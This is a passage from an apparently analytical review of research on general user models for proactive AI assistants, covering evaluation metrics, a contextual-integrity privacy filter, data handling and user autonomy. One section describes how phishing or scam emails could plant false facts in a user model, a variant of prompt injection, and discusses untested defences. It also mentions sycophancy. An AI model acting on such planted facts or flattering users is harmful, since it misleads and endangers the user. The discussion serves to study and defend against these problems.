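TP counts suggestions that got a thumbs up. FP counts those that the user rated down, dismissed or ignored. FN counts the times the user had to ask for help because Coco had not offered any. For example, one welcome suggestion, six ignored ones and two requests give an F1 of 2/10, or 0.2. The average F1 across the ten users rose from 0.199 to 0.515 during the week. On the first day, six of the ten had an F1 of zero because Coco had made no suggestion they found helpful.

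Over the week that an author used Coco, its rules became more specific. By the second day, Coco had learned that it was often good to offer help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it had learned that help was welcome while the author was filling in a "TODO", but not while they were scrolling through the document. Gumbo's rule has no comparable way to learn such a distinction from a thumbs down.

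However, F1 is only a proxy, as the researchers acknowledge, because they can't count the times someone wanted help but didn't ask. The study also had no control group using a version of Coco that didn't learn. If participants asked Coco for less as the week went on, or gave a thumbs-up more readily, the score would have risen without any improvement in timing.

The benchmark results are less favorable. Shao and colleagues took recordings of computer tasks from *OSWorld 2.0* and had a language model label the moments when each of four invented users would want help. With the Qwen 3.5 9B model and the list of rules, learning raised the average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48. It also made Coco offer help more often when none was needed. This false-alarm rate rose about fivefold, from 4.7% to 24.9% of such moments, though the researchers call the increase slight. They also point out that precision and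 accuracy improved, so Coco wasn't just interrupting more often at random.

F1 is a poor guide to annoyance, because it gives no credit for staying silent at the right time. An assistant that offered help at every single moment would score about 0.44 on this benchmark, as the last column shows. (It is calculated here from the published label counts.)

| Invented user | Test moments when help was wanted | F1 before learning | F1 after learning | F1 if always offering help |
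|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Eager hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Reserved drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the two users who want help often, and offering them help constantly would have scored even higher. Coco clearly does better than constant offers only for the learning-oriented user, and its score for that user was just as high before it learned anything. Coco learned that some people want more help than an untrained model gives them, but the benchmark provides much less evidence that it learned when to leave people alone.

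The results also don't show how much the GUM helped. Shao and colleagues tested a version of Coco without its accumulated context, and its F1 with the same model and method fell from 0.48 to 0.39. But that version lacked both the Observer's recent notes and the GUM's propositions, and losing the notes alone might explain the whole drop. Coco's memory also beat a rival system, Mem0, on four tests of recall from long conversations, but Shao and colleagues again tested the memory as a whole. To measure the GUM's contribution, they would have to remove only the propositions and keep the recent notes.

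## Privacy, manipulation and the user's autonomy

Software that can work out that someone needs a wedding suit can also pick up their bank details and their friends' messages. Shaikh and colleagues therefore put a filter, the Audit module, between the transcribed screen and the model that writes propositions. It applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. So the module has to judge whether a piece of information suits a particular recipient, rather than whether it is secret.

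### How the Audit module works

The paper's example is a computer science professor who enters a banking password on a financial website. His GUM has seen him discuss course materials with colleagues and share research papers, but it has never seen him give anyone a login or financial details. The module searches the GUM for propositions related to the new observation. It finds that he is careful about sharing access credentials, has discussed privacy concerns with students, and talks about money only with his spouse. A language model then uses these propositions to answer five questions:

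1. Is the user disclosing any new information? Yes.
2. What type of data is it? Banking credentials and financial account information.
3. Who is the data mainly about? The professor.
4. Who would receive it? An AI model, which the answer goes on to describe.
5. Should the data go to that model? No.

Because the last answer is "no", the module blocks the observation and the GUM never builds a proposition from it. A work email about a conference would pass.

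The first four questions describe the flow of information, and the fifth has the language model judge whether that flow is acceptable. The evidence is poorly suited to this judgment, because the propositions record what the professor tells his colleagues, students and spouse, whereas the recipient here is software that keeps a searchable record. One participant in the five-person trial ran into this problem. Gumbo saved inferences on sensitive topics because the Audit module had assumed that, since the participant viewed and discussed these topics with other people, recording them was acceptable too. The participant wanted a stricter standard than the context implies, and wanted the Audit module itself to be auditable. Both requests seem reasonable, since people who confide in a friend haven't agreed to have the conversation summarised and stored.

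The module also can't block sensitive data until it has read Qwen's transcript of the data. This matters little if Qwen and the module both run on the user's own computer, but if they run on a server, the data has already left the computer by the time the module blocks it.

### Testing the filter

The 18 participants in the email study also tested the filter. The researchers asked them to skip any proposition that violated their privacy preferences, and participants skipped 7 of the full system's 180, or just under 4%. The researchers also checked that no proposition reproduced a credit card number, phone number or address. But each participant saw only ten propositions from the full system, and a GUM can hold far more. At the same rate, a collection of 1,000 would include about 39 that the user objected to.

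Participants also read the system's answers about which data they had shared, and with whom. One author's answer listed services that had their email address, such as Calendly and GitHub. It also suggested that the author might not want to share data with Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, because they had never responded to its email. Each of the 18 participants chose the best answer from three versions of the system, and 11 (61.1%) chose the full version's. About six would have done so if the versions had been equally good.

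Participants gave the answers a mean rating of 6.06 out of 7, but they rated only the answers they had chosen, so seven of the 18 ratings went to a version without retrieval or revision. The ratings also measured how accurately the system described past sharing, such as who has a person's email address, and not how well it would decide what to block.

The paper doesn't report how many observations the module blocked, or how many of those it should have let through. A filter that blocked half of someone's harmless email might have drawn just as few complaints. The researchers also didn't test the full system without the filter, so participants might have flagged the same seven propositions anyway.

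The flags also cover different kinds of complaint. Two came from a participant who was surprised that the GUM had named some of their friends. The friends had no say in this, and although the Audit module's checks include who the data is about, they rely on the user's habits and cannot determine what the friends would accept. Three more flags came from a participant whose explanation concerned a false proposition the GUM had drawn from a phishing email, which is at least partly a complaint about accuracy.

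### Where the data goes

Shaikh and his co-authors want users to own their GUMs and run them on their own computers or personal infrastructure. The paper's introduction states that all data stays on the user's device, which describes the goal better than it describes the studies. In the studies, the software saved the propositions on participants' computers but processed their emails and screenshots on servers that the researchers ran and only they could access. The 70- and 72-billion-parameter models needed data-center graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. Gumbo's optional tools could also send requests to Google's Gemini. Trust in the researchers therefore mattered a great deal, and one participant said that without it, "I would never install this thing."

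LongNAP depended even more on an outside company. Shaikh and colleagues trained it on machines they managed, but they described the phone screenshots with Gemini, which they used through Google Cloud services that Stanford had approved for health data. They acknowledge that an individual would find it very hard to arrange such precautions. They suggest running everything on the device or, if that proves too difficult, using a small local model to remove private details before sending the rest to a larger model.

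By November 2026, local operation had become much more practical. In the week-long study by Shao and colleagues, Coco's Observer Agent ran a 9-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090. To reduce computation, the agent discards intermediate screenshots that barely differ from the last one it kept, and it does most of its learning while the user is idle. The Observer's inputs, outputs and memory stayed on participants' devices. The researchers collected only thumbs-ups, rejections and requests for help, with participants' consent.

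Most laptops lack a GPU comparable to an RTX 5090, so most people can't yet run a GUM this way. The protection is also incomplete, because when Coco decides to help, it gives its Execution Agent a summary of the user's context and lets that agent search the memory. If the Execution Agent runs on a company's servers, some of what the Observer has learned will go there.

ChatGPT's Computer History is a commercial product that closely resembles the GUM, although it relies on interaction events rather than continuous screen recording. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes it as off by default and limited to the apps and websites a user chooses. Constantin's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (2026) reports that it records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI processes these events on its servers, which it says don't retain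 them afterwards, and the resulting memories stay on the Mac as plain-text files. The GUM studies also combined local storage with remote processing, but with a research team in OpenAI's role. OpenAI recognises the problem of the named friends by telling users to pause collection during communications unless the other people have agreed, but this relies on users remembering to do it.

### How a phishing email changed a user model

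A GUM that runs locally can still take in text from strangers. One participant's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. The sender was presumably trying to fool the participant and altered the GUM by accident.

Shaikh and colleagues expect that attackers could do this deliberately. They compare it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A GUM is exposed to a less obvious version of this attack, because a false fact can cause harm without any instruction. Suppose a scammer's emails refer several times to the recipient's "new bank". The GUM might infer that the recipient has changed banks, and the revising step might treat each further email as confirmation. An assistant could then rely on that proposition weeks later, when nobody is thinking about the emails.

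The researchers propose three defences against malicious content meant to trick the GUM. The GUM could ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. Developers could build something like a spam filter or ad blocker to catch malicious content before the GUM processes it. The GUM could also have a component that checks whether someone is trying to trick it. The researchers didn't test any of these defences, and they expect that, without further research, such attacks can be reduced but not eliminated.

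Confirmation would probably help with the strangest claims, but a careful attacker would write something that sounds like the user, and a new GUM has too little data about the user to detect the difference. A spam filter may help less than expected, since Gmail's own filters evidently missed this email. The links that the GUM already keeps between propositions and observations might help more. An application could use them to check whether a proposition rests on something the user did or only on something a stranger sent, and ask the user before acting on the second kind.

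### Advertising, surveillance and bias

An accurate GUM would be valuable to anyone who wants to influence its owner. In the five-person trial, one participant's GUM inferred that they were unhappy with their job, and another's inferred that unread emails and notifications might be causing them stress. Both participants labeled these inferences correct. An employer could misuse the first, and an advertiser could use the second to time a sales pitch. The researchers warn against using GUMs for persuasion, advertising or surveillance, and recommend that users control and audit any access they give to outside systems.

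Local hosting can't prevent a company from building its own GUM out of what people do inside its app. As a defense, the researchers point to obfuscation software, which generates fake activity to hide the real activity. The ethics statement in the Coco paper calls for explicit, informed consent that users can withdraw, and clear disclosure of what the system observes, what it keeps and how it uses what it learns. Consent is a weak protection at work, where an employee may not feel free to refuse. Keeping the data on the device also gives employees little protection if the employer owns the device.

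Bias is another worry, since GUMs rely on language models with known biases and recommendation systems have a long record of biased suggestions. No participant raised concerns about biased inferences, but that isn't very reassuring because both groups were small and the researchers recruited mainly around their own university. They recommend testing GUMs in a wider range of difficult cases before deployment.

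### The privacy paradox

People often say they care about their privacy but then give it up for some benefit. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and Shaikh and his co-authors argue that GUMs could intensify it. The more data a GUM has, the more accurate it becomes and the better its suggestions are, which gives the user a reason to share more. The two participants who asked to keep Gumbo began thinking of ways to give it more data, despite their initial concerns about privacy. One wished it could see their phone, and the other said they would bring in more of their personal work.

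According to the researchers, this cycle is reasonable if the GUM is private and safe, but it could backfire if the GUM risks accidental disclosure or a security breach. Users can't judge that risk from the quality of the suggestions, because a weakness in the data store stays hidden until someone exploits it. After a month of excellent help, they have learned almost nothing about whether their data is safe, even though the GUM now holds much more of it. Participants in the trial could rely on their personal ties to the researchers, but most users of a commercial product would have only the company's assurances.

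### Being observed and described

Participants took plain facts about themselves calmly. One asked of such a proposition, "What's so special about this?" They were more divided about propositions that evaluated their values, skills or habits, even ones they had labeled correct. One participant felt judged when their GUM inferred that they were struggling to fix bugs in a research project. Another felt "so validated" by a proposition about stress. Two others found such statements entertaining and didn't take them seriously.

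Some of the bluntness probably comes from the prompt, which asks for accurate and truthful assessments. The researchers defend this by arguing that an assistant can't help with a difficulty that the GUM omits for the sake of politeness.

Two participants sometimes forgot that Gumbo was watching. One of them had at first wondered whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day. A third stayed aware of it throughout and found it "kind of scary", while a fourth had no reservations. Forgetting makes a system like this comfortable to use, but it also weakens the consent people gave at the start, since they may later open a medical result or a private message without considering that Gumbo will read it.

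Autonomy also depends on what the assistant leaves alone. The participant who enjoyed planning travel was glad that Gumbo "didn't try to redo the whole thing" when it suggested changes to their honeymoon schedule, although it could have produced a full plan. This shows the kind of restraint a user model might make possible, but it is only one case, and the researchers didn't test whether removing the proposition about travel planning would have changed the suggestion.

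### What people do and what they want

The honeymoon was an easy case because the participant's actions matched what they wanted. The GUM paper also raises a harder case, based on a distinction in psychology between a person's ideal self and true self. An accurate GUM might help its owner cancel meetings with an advisor to free up time for making and eating ice cream. The owner might appreciate this at the time without being better off for it. The authors disagree about this, and in a joking footnote the first author maintains that the "Real Them" would enjoy procrastinating.

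LongNAP's training makes the conflict worse. If someone always opens YouTube when difficult paper reviews arrive, predicting YouTube earns the reward. An assistant that acts on this prediction would open YouTube for them. The released demonstration, powerNAP, keeps training on new activity. If it were combined with such an assistant, it could learn from a habit the assistant had helped strengthen.

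Shaikh and colleagues see a parallel with filter bubbles, in which social media shows people more of what they already favor, and with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Coco learns from whether people accept its help, which is better evidence that they wanted it. But people also accept help they later regret. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns or give too much weight to passing behavior.

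Always favoring the ideal self would also be a problem, because the assistant would be enforcing its own guess about what the user ought to want. It might, for example, hide the ice cream videos until the writer finished the draft. That guess would rest on poor evidence, since a screen shows what people do far more clearly than what they wish they did.

Gumbo already has one possible remedy, a page where users can view, edit, add and delete propositions. This works well for mistakes that users notice, but checking the page is a lot of work if the GUM generates several propositions for each observation. The paper also doesn't describe a way to stop the GUM from inferring a deleted proposition again. Editing does little for a user who procrastinates, since the proposition about procrastinating is true. It would be more useful for them to add a proposition saying that they want to finish their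 draft before watching anything, which the GUM might never infer from their behavior.

The researchers also consider showing users a softened version of the propositions, or none at all. One participant would have preferred to hide propositions about their abilities, even true ones, and see only the suggestions. Hiding them would spare people some discomfort, but Gumbo would keep using propositions that users could no longer correct. Users would also lose a useful reminder that Gumbo was still active, which some participants realised only when they went back to the list.

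The same participant suggested that Gumbo ask before relying on a low-confidence proposition, though they conceded that its unconfirmed assumptions had led to useful suggestions. Asking about every uncertain proposition would bring back the interruptions that Gumbo was supposed to limit. The GUM's confidence scores are also a poor guide to when to ask, since many low-scoring propositions are true. Gumbo would do better to ask when a mistake would have serious consequences or the subject is sensitive, whatever the score.

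The most promising remedy for the conflict between habits and wishes is to ask people about their values. The LongNAP paper cites research that does this to steer social media feeds and suggests similar methods for LongNAP as future work. People may describe themselves as more disciplined than they want to be on a Friday evening, so their answers would need to be easy to change. Still, a person who says "help me get back to the paper, but leave my weekends alone" gives the assistant information that a month of screenshots might not.
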